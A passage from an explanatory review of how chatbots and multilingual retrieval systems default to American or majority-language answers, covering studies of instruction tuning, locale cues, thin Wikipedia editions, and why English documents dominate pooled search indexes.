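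These results are LocQA's most direct evidence about poorly documented regions, because none of its 12 languages has very little digital text. Its English questions have answers for only seven countries, including South Africa but not Nigeria, Kenya or India, where many people would ask in English.

### Why chat models mention the United States more

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters before and after this instruction tuning, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. Every prompt began with three example questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2, to help the base models answer in the right format.

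US bias rose after tuning in every model family, while bias between countries sharing a language tended to fall. The researchers attribute this to tuned models listing more answers. The number of valid answers per question correlated strongly with US bias (r = 0.95), but its correlation with the fall in bias between countries sharing a language was weaker and not statistically significant.

The score counts any mention of the American answer, and a longer list is more likely to include it. The increase therefore doesn't show that tuned models mislead people more often. It may partly reflect a tendency to give several answers when the question has more than one.

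### When language decides the answer

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, counted only the country whose rules an answer mainly used. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Chat without search. One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses, and a second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample of 150 responses.

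With no added instructions, about 51% of the answers in Chinese used China's rules and 1% used American ones. In English, 24% used American rules, and most of the rest compared countries or stayed general. These figures combine the paper's results for American and Chinese models. The US default that LocQA found across languages is almost absent from the answers in Chinese, partly because Wang and Suresh didn't count passing mentions of the United States.

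A Chinese student living in Canada who asks in Chinese about health insurance, without naming a country, would often get China's rules. The language of a question is a reasonable basis for guessing the country, but the guess is wrong for speakers who live elsewhere. People outside the United States who write in English can also get the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

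When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses used American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese responses used China's. RAG developers often ask for short, direct answers too, which may have the same effect, but the experiment didn't include retrieval.

### Knowledge that appears when the country does

A model can give a wrong default answer even when it is able to produce the local one. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual colour of pumpkins in Japan, when the question mentioned the country. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in seven models, using questions with one American and one local option. They compared English questions that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" with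 the same questions asked in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country.

Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The gain was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 37 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali.

However, some of these questions need hardly any cultural knowledge. One asks which city the user most likely lives in, Chicago or Istanbul, and "I live in Turkey" reveals the answer. On the city questions, Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers rose from 43% to 100%. On questions about customs from an existing test, *CulturalBench*, it rose from 75% to 86%. The 11-point gain is probably a better estimate of the cultural knowledge the model had but wasn't using.

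Clues other than a country's name can also help. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, removed much of the gap. A question about food or money may therefore already contain a word that indicates the locale, but a question about the emergency number usually won't.

Naming the country can also make responses more uniform and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues had models respond 30 times to each of 24 open-ended prompts, including a recipe for a local dish and a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars. When the prompts named the country, the average cosine similarity between responses rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the responses as more stereotyped. The changes in similarity are small, and nobody from the countries concerned judged the responses. Uniformity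 could be a problem for questions with many valid answers, such as what families cook, but not for questions with one correct answer, such as an emergency number.

The researchers also changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They calculated the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a country, then added it while Gemma 2 9B was answering. For Turkey, this raised the share of local answers from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. The open-ended responses were more varied and less stereotyped than those with the country in the prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals.

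### Training with locale labels

*MAPLE* tests whether a model can learn during training which facts belong to which country. The researchers trained small models from scratch on English-language news. For some models, each article began with its web address, country and continent. The control models trained on the same articles without these labels.

They also built a test, LocalNewsQA, with 18,700 multiple-choice questions in English about 17 countries, including Nigeria, Ghana, Tanzania, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. Of the questions, 17,000 name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, and each is paired with two countries that have different answers. The model gets each of these questions twice, first with a label for one country in the prompt and then with a label for the other. A model passes if its preference moves towards the right answer for each country when the label changes.

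| Model size (parameters) | Labels in the prompt only (% passed) | Labels in training and in the prompt (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 21.4 | 24.1 |

Training with labels added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. Without a label in the prompt, the two attempts are identical and no model can pass. Most of the successes therefore came from naming the country in the prompt. The larger model used that information much better but still failed about three-quarters of the pairs. Both models are very small by current standards, so their pass rates are weak evidence of how a frontier model would use the same label.

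The web address was the most useful label in training, and adding the country and continent helped little. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, such as "ng" for Nigeria. But leaving a continent's news out of training made the model worse at predicting text from there, with or without labels.

RAG systems could apply this idea by keeping each passage's web address in the prompt to help the model identify which country the passage concerns. This is an inference from the training results, and *MAPLE* did not test it with retrieved passages.

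### When the system searches

Search could correct a model's default or reinforce it. Many systems have a language model rewrite the question before searching. If that model defaults to the United States, it might add "US" to a question about emergency numbers. The search would then return reliable American sources that give 911 as the number, and the citations would make the wrong answer more convincing. This effect is plausible but unmeasured, because the studies of defaults described above did not include search.

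Rewriting a query can also add the right place. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT estimates a user's general location from their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and may then turn a request for good restaurants "near me" into a search for top restaurants in San Francisco. It can also use facts saved from earlier chats. The page's examples are about restaurants, so they don't show that ChatGPT adds a country to a question about tax or emergency services when the user gives no sign that location matters.

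*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared three widely used models with and without web search, using questions from people's real conversations with chatbots. A US-centred perspective was one of the four most common failures. Web search did not consistently improve the responses, which is a reason to doubt that it automatically corrects the US-centred default. However, this finding covers factual accuracy, safety and fairness together, so it does not measure how much search changes that default.

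A system can identify the right country and still answer incorrectly. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a question about the public sector's role in AI adoption in South Korea. The collection had no documents on this topic for South Korea, so the retriever returned passages about the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. The answering model then presented the information in them as facts about South Korea. This error was not inevitable, since in similar cases the model's answers noted that the sources came from elsewhere.

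A filter can exclude passages about other countries. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) presents a system that detects a country named in the question, including in phrases such as "Chinese regulations", and keeps only that country's documents. If it finds no documents for an EU member state, it adds EU-level rules, which also apply there. When a question names no country, a filter like this must get the locale from another source, and some systems infer the target culture in a planning step.

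A system could look for the user's country in earlier conversations, but the relevant one is hard to find. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could use personal details from past chats to answer questions such as which mobile carriers are reliable. The chat that reveals where someone lives may be about something else, so its embedding can be far from the question's. On the hardest questions, which depended on the user's location, age, religion or culture, a standard search placed a relevant chat in its top five less than 1% of the time. The researchers chose relevant chats that were unlike the question and distracting ones that resembled it, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. Saving the user's country as a separate fact would avoid this search.

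### Location, privacy and asking the user

Without a location, a chatbot may give a person at risk of suicide an emergency number for the wrong country. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study in which most of the chatbots gave American emergency numbers when the researchers supplied no location. Scienceline reports that of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. Entering a location helped, but only just over half of the apps then gave the right number.

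For an emergency number, the user's current location is usually better evidence than their language. A Kenyan on holiday in Spain needs the Spanish number, whether they ask in English or Swahili. But a device's location doesn't show which country's rules the user is asking about. If the same person asks when their tax return is due, they probably mean in Kenya. Similarly, a migrant may ask about a pension or passport from their country of origin.

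The privacy risk depends on how precise the location is and who receives it. ChatGPT may share a general location with outside search providers, but OpenAI says it doesn't send them the IP address. Sharing the device's exact location is off by default. In DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai chatbot, even sharing the user's approximate city is off by default, and DuckDuckGo removes the IP address before sending a request to the company that runs the model.

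OpenAI deletes the exact location after using it, but the answer stays in the chat history, as PPC Land points out. A list of nearby clinics can reveal where someone was, and perhaps why, even without the coordinates. The country alone is enough to apply most national rules, such as a voting age, or to choose an emergency number, so a system could use it without sending anyone the user's city. There is a good case for using only the country by default, as long as the user can see and change it.

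The system can also ask the user which country they mean. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about the user's likely city when it had no cultural context. Declining is sensible when the question gives so little information, but the benchmark counts it as a failure to answer.

Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location when a question depends on national rules and the user hasn't named a country. They acknowledge that frequent questions slow people down and may burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. They did not test clarifying questions with users, so how much these would help is unknown.

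Wang and Suresh suggest that when a system has to answer before it knows the country, it should start by stating which country it assumes. In an emergency, this is better than asking because it doesn't delay the answer. If the answer is "In Spain, call 112", someone in Spain has the number and anyone else can see that it may not be theirs.

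## What local knowledge the searchable collections contain

A system that identifies a question as being about Ethiopia still needs a document with the answer, and it may lack one for three reasons. Sometimes nobody has written the fact down. Sometimes the fact is in a local newspaper, a government notice or a journal that the collection leaves out. And sometimes the collection has an article on the subject, but the text is too short, repetitive or badly translated to be useful. The first problem requires someone to record the knowledge, the second to add the documents, and the third to improve the text.

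### Wikipedia's small editions

Much of the research on multilingual RAG uses systems that search Wikipedia, whose language editions differ enormously in size. The table gives figures for December 2026, with rounded estimates of first-language speakers.

| Edition | Articles | Active users | First-language speakers | Quality tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | 380 million | not rated |
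| Hausa | 122,404 | 273 | 50 million | 1 |
| Sundanese | 63,075 | 72 | 30 million | 3 |
| Assamese | 27,059 | 170 | 15 million | 1 |
| Amharic | 15,753 | 71 | 35 million | 2 |

English Wikipedia has about one article for every 50 native speakers, while Amharic Wikipedia has about one for every 2,000. The Oromo and Kirundi editions are smaller still, with 1,973 and 730 articles.

The quality tiers come from Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* They took the filters that developers use to clean up web pages and applied them to every edition except English. One filter removed characters from the wrong script, such as Latin letters in Cherokee text, and another removed exact copies of other articles. A third looked for near-copies, using the Jaccard similarity of two articles:

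$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A and B are the sets of short pieces of text from the two articles. If each article has 40 pieces and they share 38, there are 42 different pieces in total, and J is 38/42, or about 0.90. The filter treated any pair with J above 0.85 as duplicates.

Together, the filters removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, so most of the discarded articles were short. Tier 1 editions lost the least and Tier 4 editions the most. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 articles about different places contain the same single sentence, which names the municipality and region but not the place itself. Cebuano, spoken in the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except English, but bots created about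 99% of them.

A good tier mainly means that an edition has little repetition. The median Assamese article has 358 words, more than the German median of 317, yet the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly English text copied from English Wikipedia. Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic, is also in Tier 1, with a median article of 11 words. The Amharic median is 27 words. An Amharic word can express more than an English one, but 27 words is still only a sentence or two, with little room for more than a definition.

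The filters also miss most translated text. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked the editing history of 889 articles for signs of bots or of Wikipedia's own translation tool. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European editions. This rough check identified bots by usernames ending in "bot". It also flagged articles where such accounts made up most of the recent editors, so a bot that only repairs links could trigger it. It would miss text pasted in from another translation program.

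Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia has more articles than the main Arabic edition (1.63 million compared with 1.34 million) but far fewer active users (319 compared with 5,443). Many of the Egyptian edition's articles are automatic translations that follow a template. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on such text did worse than models trained on articles written by people.

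Machine translation can also help an edition grow. *The AI Democratization Paradox*, a study of more than 100 editions, found that better translation software led editors to create many more articles without lowering quality or readership. However, well-resourced editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones, so the software widened the gap in size.

### What thin and translated articles do to a search

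The effect of such articles on retrieval is largely unmeasured, but some of it follows from how embeddings work. The 48 identical Dagbani articles have identical embeddings. Unless the developer adds each article's title to its passage, the retriever can't distinguish the towns, and copies of one sentence could fill all five places in the prompt.

A translated article can help someone who asks in Swahili about a subject that English sources cover well. But it usually contains only what the English article did, so it adds few of the local facts needed to answer region-embedded questions. A poor translation may also make the answer worse. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* reports this effect, although it studied passages that the system had translated after retrieving them.

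Deleting all the weak articles would be risky. When Tatariya and colleagues trained small language models on the filtered editions, most did about as well as models trained on the full text, which suggests that the deleted articles added little useful training data. But for Acehnese, an Indonesian language whose edition lost more than half of its 13,000 articles, the model's score on a topic-classification test fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk is probably greater in retrieval, because a two-sentence article may be the only one that contains a particular fact. Removing exact copies is safer than removing all short articles.

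### Facts that only the local edition has

Small Wikipedia editions contain facts that larger ones leave out. *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the Cantonese edition with the much larger Mandarin Chinese one, and the Bavarian edition with the German one. Cantonese and Bavarian each have more than 10 million speakers, but both are in class 1 on the scale described earlier, which runs from 0 to 5, with 5 the best-resourced.

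The researchers matched articles on the same subject and kept the pairs in which both the local article and its opening section were longer. That left about 5% of the Cantonese pairs and 4% of the Bavarian ones. An annotator fluent in both varieties looked for facts in the local opening section that were missing from the standard one, and wrote questions about them in Mandarin or German. This produced 294 questions from Cantonese articles and 178 from Bavarian ones. For 68% of the Cantonese questions and 56% of the Bavarian ones, the annotators couldn't find the answer in the full standard article.

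The annotators also discarded many articles as near-direct translations, including 261 of the 497 Bavarian articles they inspected. Bavarian Wikipedia is in Tier 1, so even a high-tier Wikipedia can contain many translated articles.

The team tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss, and used gpt-oss-20B to judge whether each answer was correct. A manual check of 50 judgements found one mistake. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

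| Text given with the question | Cantonese questions (% correct) | Bavarian questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–20 | 12–24 |
| Opening of the standard article | 10–33 | 12–27 |
| Opening of the local article | 69–89 | 60–81 |
| Both openings | 65–86 | 57–77 |

One question was about the origin of the name Hiatamadl, a folk dance from Bavaria and Austria. With no article supplied, Qwen 2.5 72B answered that the word came from a dialect spoken around Vienna and meant roughly "here we dance". Given the opening of the German article, it answered that the name meant "hill girl". According to the Bavarian article, the name comes from a song whose title means "I don't like shepherd girls", and the model answered correctly when given that text.

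The standard article's opening could hardly have helped much, because the annotators chose facts it lacked. The more useful result is that the models could read Cantonese and Bavarian well enough to find the answer. Translating the Cantonese text into Mandarin beforehand raised the judged score of only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

A working RAG system would probably do worse, because the researchers gave the models the right passage instead of making them search for it. The opening section made little difference on another 126 questions they wrote about facts from further down the local articles. Cantonese and Bavarian are closely related to languages with abundant training text, but Amharic and Oromo are not.

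Only 36% of the Cantonese articles and 37% of the Bavarian ones were about the region where people speak the language. Others were about Japanese footballers or the Doppler effect. A local-language edition is therefore a poor substitute for a collection chosen by place. Such an edition can fill gaps in a larger one, but tests can't detect that benefit if their gold documents are all in English, as in the *MKQA* subset described earlier.

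### Collections made for cultural knowledge

Some researchers have built collections specifically about culture, such as CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia, and CultureBank, which draws on TikTok and Reddit posts. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues combined these with two other sources for their experiments. They found that about 19% of CultureAtlas entries and 25% of CultureBank entries concerned the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

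When a question names Ethiopia, the harm comes from gaps in the collection, such as the lack of direct information about the Ethiopian Coffee club. A large American share does no harm by itself in this case, because a good retriever can pass over the American entries. The share matters more directly when a question names no country, since an American entry is then more likely to be among the closest matches.

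### Documents that exist but are not in the collection

Published text can be hard to collect. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a dataset of Wikipedia articles in 50 languages and the web pages they cite, lists paywalls, tests that block bots, and deleted or renamed pages among the reasons the text of many sources was poor. Other documents are free to download but are in a format that is hard to search.

Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026), in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, collected such documents from 151 openly licensed Indonesian journals. Their dataset, IndoSoSci, began as 21,500 PDF files. Copying text line by line from a PDF can mix columns, footnotes and tables, so the team labelled the layout of 500 pages by hand and trained a model to extract the main text. They then cut the text into about 650,000 chunks.

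Much of this text described statistical methods or argued for a scholar's own interpretation. The team used a language model, Sailor2 20B Chat, to extract only statements of fact about Indonesian culture. The resulting entries, about 102,000 in total, amount to 7% of the original text.

To search the entries, the system first prompts the answering model to write a hypothetical answer to the question. This answer may be false, but it resembles a factual entry more closely than the question does, so its embedding is a better search query. The retriever then adds the 20 closest entries to the prompt.

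*IndoCulture* contains 2,429 three-option questions about customs in 11 Indonesian provinces, so guessing would score 33%. The prompts named the province, and some runs also added passages from Indonesian Wikipedia.

| Model | No retrieval (%) | Journal facts (%) | Journal facts and Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B Chat | 60.6 | 65.3 | 66.3 |
| Sailor2 8B Chat | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
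| Sailor2 20B Chat | 75.4 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4 32B | 70.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |

The journals helped every model, but Wikipedia provided much of the same benefit. In a separate comparison of average scores, adding journal facts to Wikipedia raised accuracy for all seven models tested by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, or about 7 to 36 questions, so the journals probably contain some facts that Wikipedia lacks. In that comparison, Wikipedia alone beat the journals alone for six of the seven models. For a developer with little time, Indonesian Wikipedia is the better place to start.

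Indonesian Wikipedia has over 800,000 articles, though. Where the local Wikipedia has only 2,000, journals or government reports could add much more, if they exist. Kartiyasa and colleagues found articles only in Indonesian and English, but people in Indonesia speak more than 700 languages, many of which probably have no journals.

### What nobody has written down

Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* estimates that over 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages lack support on mainstream devices and software, so their speakers produce little digital text. Even among languages with substantial numbers of speakers, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) classifies 27% as having almost no digital presence. It also notes that many African languages have rich oral traditions that digital collections lack.

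Wikipedia can't easily fill this gap, because its rules require published sources. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatically written articles, editors in lower-resourced languages struggle partly because they lack suitable sources in their own languages. An elder's account of why a village holds a festival may be the best available evidence, but an editor can't cite it until someone publishes it.

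Encyclopedias also leave out much that people write down. A clinic's new opening hours may appear only on its door or in a WhatsApp group. Small editions have particular trouble keeping up with recent changes. The Amharic edition has 71 active users, who can hardly keep its 15,753 articles up to date. Collections made from journals also go out of date. IndoSoSci uses articles downloaded in early 2025, so it lacks anything published later.

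Whoever builds a collection also decides which version of a culture it presents. Tatariya and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that non-native speakers wrote the Yoruba and Twi editions, without the accent marks that readers need. The IndoSoSci team used a language model to select which statements counted as cultural facts. They wanted to keep widely accepted facts and leave out individual scholars' opinions, which is reasonable for answering exam-style questions. But customs are often disputed, and a minority's account may survive only as one scholar's opinion. In the team's example, a journal article's argument about the history of a traditional snack became an entry that states only the snack's origin and ingredients.

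Recording speech would add knowledge that no written source has. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes a proposal to transcribe oral community knowledge with speech recognition and make it available through RAG. It also argues that anyone using indigenous knowledge must negotiate with the community over its needs and what the material means. The negotiation should cover whether outsiders may search the recordings, since some stories are only for certain listeners. Speech recognition is weakest in languages with few transcribed recordings, so a speaker of the language would need to check the text. Storing the storyteller's village and the date with each passage, if the storyteller agrees, would let the model present a story as one person's account rather than the custom of a whole people.

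## Why English documents rise to the top of a pooled index

A local document can help only if the search finds it. In a pooled index, which mixes documents in all languages, an Amharic passage competes with millions of English ones for about five places in the prompt. English passages have an advantage regardless of how well they answer the question, because there are more of them and because developers train embedding models on more English text than text in most other languages. English passages may also rank highly because they contain the answer, and researchers have struggled to separate this cause from the other two.

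### The effect of size

Suppose a retriever gives every passage a random similarity score. The scores all come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), each is independent of the others, and neither the language nor the content of a passage makes any difference. On average, the best of 10 passages then scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 scores about 3.24 above it. For n passages, the expected best score is

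$$E[M_n]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of scores below x.

If 10 passages are in Amharic and 1,000 are in English, the best English passage will usually outrank the best Amharic one, even if the retriever treats the languages identically. Each of the 1,010 passages then has the same chance of ranking first, so an Amharic passage ranks first about 1% of the time, and at least one appears in the top five about 5% of the time.

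Real retrievers tend to give a passage a higher score if it contains the answer, but the more passages it competes with, the higher it must score to rank near the top. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, searched a Wikipedia collection with 25 million English passages and 1.6 million Korean ones. If one Korean passage had the answer and scored 5 standard deviations above the mean, while all the others scored at random, about one in 3.5 million of the others would beat it. Among the Korean passages alone, that is fewer than one on average, so the right passage would usually come first. The English passages would add about seven more, which is usually enough to push it out of the top five.

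This model is only a rough guide. Most English passages are unrelated to the question, which leaves far fewer than 25 million competing. But passages about the same subject, such as different countries' emergency numbers, tend to score highly together. A larger collection is also more likely to contain the answer, but for a region-embedded question, whose answer is mainly in local sources, the extra English passages are mostly competitors.

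Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, describe the same effect with a formula. If each irrelevant passage has a probability p of scoring higher than the right one, and the index has n passages, the chance that at least one does so is

$$P=1-(1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

When p is one in a million, P is about 1% for an index of 10,000 passages and about 63% for an index of a million. The formula also assumes the passages are independent.

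The researchers then measured the effect using questions from Bing. A question scored 1 if the right passage ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, with 0 for lower ranks. Their best embedding model averaged 0.915 with about 10,000 passages in the index, 0.561 with a million and 0.286 with 8.8 million. The test was in English, so a preference between languages did not affect these scores.

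Some of the added passages probably also answered the question but weren't marked as correct. To rule this out, the team filled the index with strings of random letters instead. With 100 million of them, a random string outranked the right passage for 7% of questions. This never happened with keyword search. The errors were far more common than the theory predicted, because the embeddings crowd into a small part of the available space.

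These models are old, but the effect persists. In *As We May Search* (2026), a ranking score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.990 to 0.910 as the collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents.

When a pooled collection is mostly in one language, most of the added documents competing for the top ranks are in that language too. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that an embedding retriever returned more documents in the languages that were more common in the collection. Keyword search mostly returned documents in the language of the question, since it relies on shared words.

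But size only partly explains why English passages rank so high. Japanese had 27 million passages in Park and Lee's collection, more than English, partly because its passages were shorter. Yet for questions in Spanish, 29% of the top 50 passages were in English and less than 2% were in Japanese.

### Uneven training

Many studies of multilingual RAG, including Park and Lee's, use a freely available embedding model called BGE-M3. Its training data cover 194 languages, but 43.9% of the data are in English and 20.5% in Chinese, according to *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The other 192 languages average less than 0.2% each.

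An embedding model trained on few examples in a language may place a question and its answer further apart than it would in English, or fail to distinguish between two related passages. A passage in that language then scores lower than an equally relevant English one.

*When Does Mixing Help?* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent English best. The researchers blended the embeddings of the same query in two languages. Adding English to a Chinese query improved the search even when every document was in Chinese, but adding Chinese to an English query always worsened searches of English documents. English was also the most helpful language to add for searching documents in every other language tested.

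More training can reduce the imbalance. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, trained two models further on matching words, sentences and documents in different languages. This reduced the models' language biases and improved retrieval most in the model that had been worse at matching texts across languages. However, low-resource languages often lack the matching texts this training requires.

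### Measuring preference by translating the documents

Park and Lee test whether a retriever prefers certain languages by translating a passage, which keeps its content the same, and comparing its rank before and after. If the rank improves, the retriever probably ranked the passage lower because of its original language. Counting how many top passages are in each language can't show whether the retriever has such a preference, because English passages may be more numerous or more relevant.

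They call their measure MultiLingualRankShift, and it works in three steps. The retriever first finds 50 passages for a question. A translation model then translates those that aren't in the question's language into a chosen target language. Finally, an embedding model ranks the passages again. For the set T of translated passages, the score is

$$\text{MLRS}=100\times\frac{\sum_{d\in T}\max(r_d^{\text{before}}-r_d^{\text{after}},\,0)}{\sum_{d\in T}(r_d^{\text{before}}-1)}$$

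Here r is a passage's rank, with 1 the best. The numerator is the total number of places that passages gained, not counting any they lost. The denominator is the most they could have gained, if each had moved to first place. The final score is the average of this fraction over all questions.

Suppose a question in Korean retrieves four passages, and the target language is also Korean.

| Passage's original language | Rank before | Rank after | Places gained | Most it could gain |
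|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 3 | not translated | not translated |
| English | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| French | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Japanese | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The translated passages gained 3 places out of a possible 6, so the score is 50.

One of Park and Lee's real examples is a Korean question about when slavery ended in the British Caribbean. An English passage with the answer ranked 34th, too low to reach the answering model. After the team translated the passage into Korean, it ranked second.

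The researchers tested eight languages in detail, using the translated English questions in *MKQA*. Scores were high when the target was the question's own language. With BGE-M3, they ranged from 39 for Portuguese to 56 for English. But scores were often even higher when the target was English. French questions scored 43 with French as the target and 47 with English, and Korean questions scored 41 with Korean and 43 with English. Most other combinations scored between 33 and 39.

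Those lower scores are close to what chance would produce, so they are weak evidence of even a moderate preference. Because the measure ignores losses, putting n passages in random order gives an average score of 100 × (n + 1)/(3n), which is 34 for 50 passages. Only the differences between languages reveal much about preference.

The translations can also distort the result. A Japanese page about baseball was translated as "Changing the line-up" repeatedly, and it rose from 31st to 5th for a question about basketball free throws. But when the team used GPT-4o-mini for the translations in a 100-question test, the pattern was similar and the differences between languages were larger.

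### Where the correct documents are

Park and Lee concluded in 2025 that retrievers prefer both English and the language of the question. In the 2026 paper, they and their co-authors argue that most of the apparent English preference comes from the test itself.

The team checked which Wikipedia editions contained the gold documents, those marked as having the answer. It used the 2,827 *MKQA* questions that have such labels, each in 13 languages (36,751 in total). English Wikipedia had a gold document for 73.3% of them. No other edition in the main results had one for more than 1.4%, and Korean had one for 0.8%. So in such a test, ranking an English document first will often be correct.

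However, the labels originally pointed to English pages, and the researchers found the Korean equivalents by following Wikipedia's links between languages. The figures therefore leave out equivalents with missing links and other Korean pages that contain the answer, so they don't mean that Korean Wikipedia can answer fewer than 1% of the questions. In practice, retrieval still raised Qwen3-235B's score on Korean questions from 27.5% to 42.3%.

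The team also asked GPT-4o-mini which language's culture each question was about. Even when the subject was local, the local edition usually lacked a gold page. The Korean edition had one for 12.5% of questions about places or cultures linked to Korean, and the Russian edition had one for 25% of those linked to Russian.

### Removing the other causes with a regression

Park and colleagues tried to separate preference from these other causes with a measure called Debiased Language Preference (DeLP). It starts with the earlier rank-shift score for each pair of question language and document language. A regression then predicts that score from six things:

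- the document language's share of the top 50 passages (the paper calls this exposure)
- the size of the collection in that language
- the typical length of its passages
- how often it has a gold document
- how many questions are about its culture
- whether the question and the document are in the same language

The part of the score that the regression can't predict is treated as the retriever's own preference. For a pair of languages with score s, the calculation is

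$$\text{DeLP}=s-\hat{s}+\mu$$

where ŝ is the predicted score and μ is the average score over all pairs. Adding μ only puts the result back on the original scale. If a pair scored 45, the regression predicted 44, and the average was 39, its DeLP would be 40, just above average. The researchers used ridge regression, which keeps the weights on the predictors small so that none of them dominates when several rise and fall together.

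The table averages the paper's results for questions in Korean, Chinese, French, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

| Language of the documents | Original score | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| English | 46.4 | 39.7 |
| Any other language | 36.2 | 37.5 |

After the adjustment, the preference for English over the other foreign languages fell from about 10 points to about 2, but the preference for the question's own language remained.

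#### How much the regression can show

The averages hide a lot of variation between languages. After the adjustment, documents in the question's own language scored highest for only four of the eight question languages: English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. English documents still scored highest for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Korean questions scored marginally higher with Japanese documents than with Korean ones. The adjustment also raised the same-language score for Portuguese by 6 points and lowered the one for Spanish by 3, and it is hard to see why two such similar languages would change so differently. Eight languages give only 64 pairs of question and document language, which is a small sample for separating the effects of six causes that tend to occur together.

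Exposure, a language's share of the top 50 passages, is a more serious problem because it depends partly on the size of the collection and partly on the retriever's language bias. Adjusting for it is a bit like testing whether an employer favours men after adjusting for how many men it hired. The adjustment may remove some real bias toward English along with the effect of size. Exposure's correlation with the original scores is above 0.99, so it alone could account for most of the change.

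Park and Lee had found almost the same correlation, 0.986, and took it as a sign that their measure worked. The later paper interprets it as a sign that the measure captured exposure instead of preference, but the correlation alone can't show which interpretation is right.

The 2026 paper reports that the correlation with exposure falls to about 0.14 after the adjustment. But a regression is meant to remove the link between the scores and the predictors, so the drop is little evidence that the remainder is really preference. The same-language predictor is also a problem, because an ordinary regression would use it to remove the whole average same-language advantage. How much of that advantage survives therefore depends partly on how strongly the ridge method shrinks the predictor's weight.

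In a more direct test, the researchers also varied the share of gold answers that were in English rather than Korean, from none to all, while keeping the retriever's preference fixed. A measure of preference alone should hardly have changed. But the original score varied by 10.35 points and DeLP by 9.56, an improvement of less than 8%, so DeLP still depends heavily on the language of the gold answers.

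The count of gold documents is more convincing than the regression. It shows that results on *MKQA* can't distinguish a retriever that wrongly prefers English from one that correctly finds the English page. The cause matters to a developer, who has to decide whether to improve the retriever or the collection, but it makes no immediate difference to someone asking a question, who gets English sources either way.

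### Giving every language the same documents

A simpler way to remove the effects of size and gold documents is to build a collection in which every passage exists in every language. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *LANGSAE EDITING*, with 488 passages in each of 10 languages. A question in Chinese then had ten equally correct passages, one per language.

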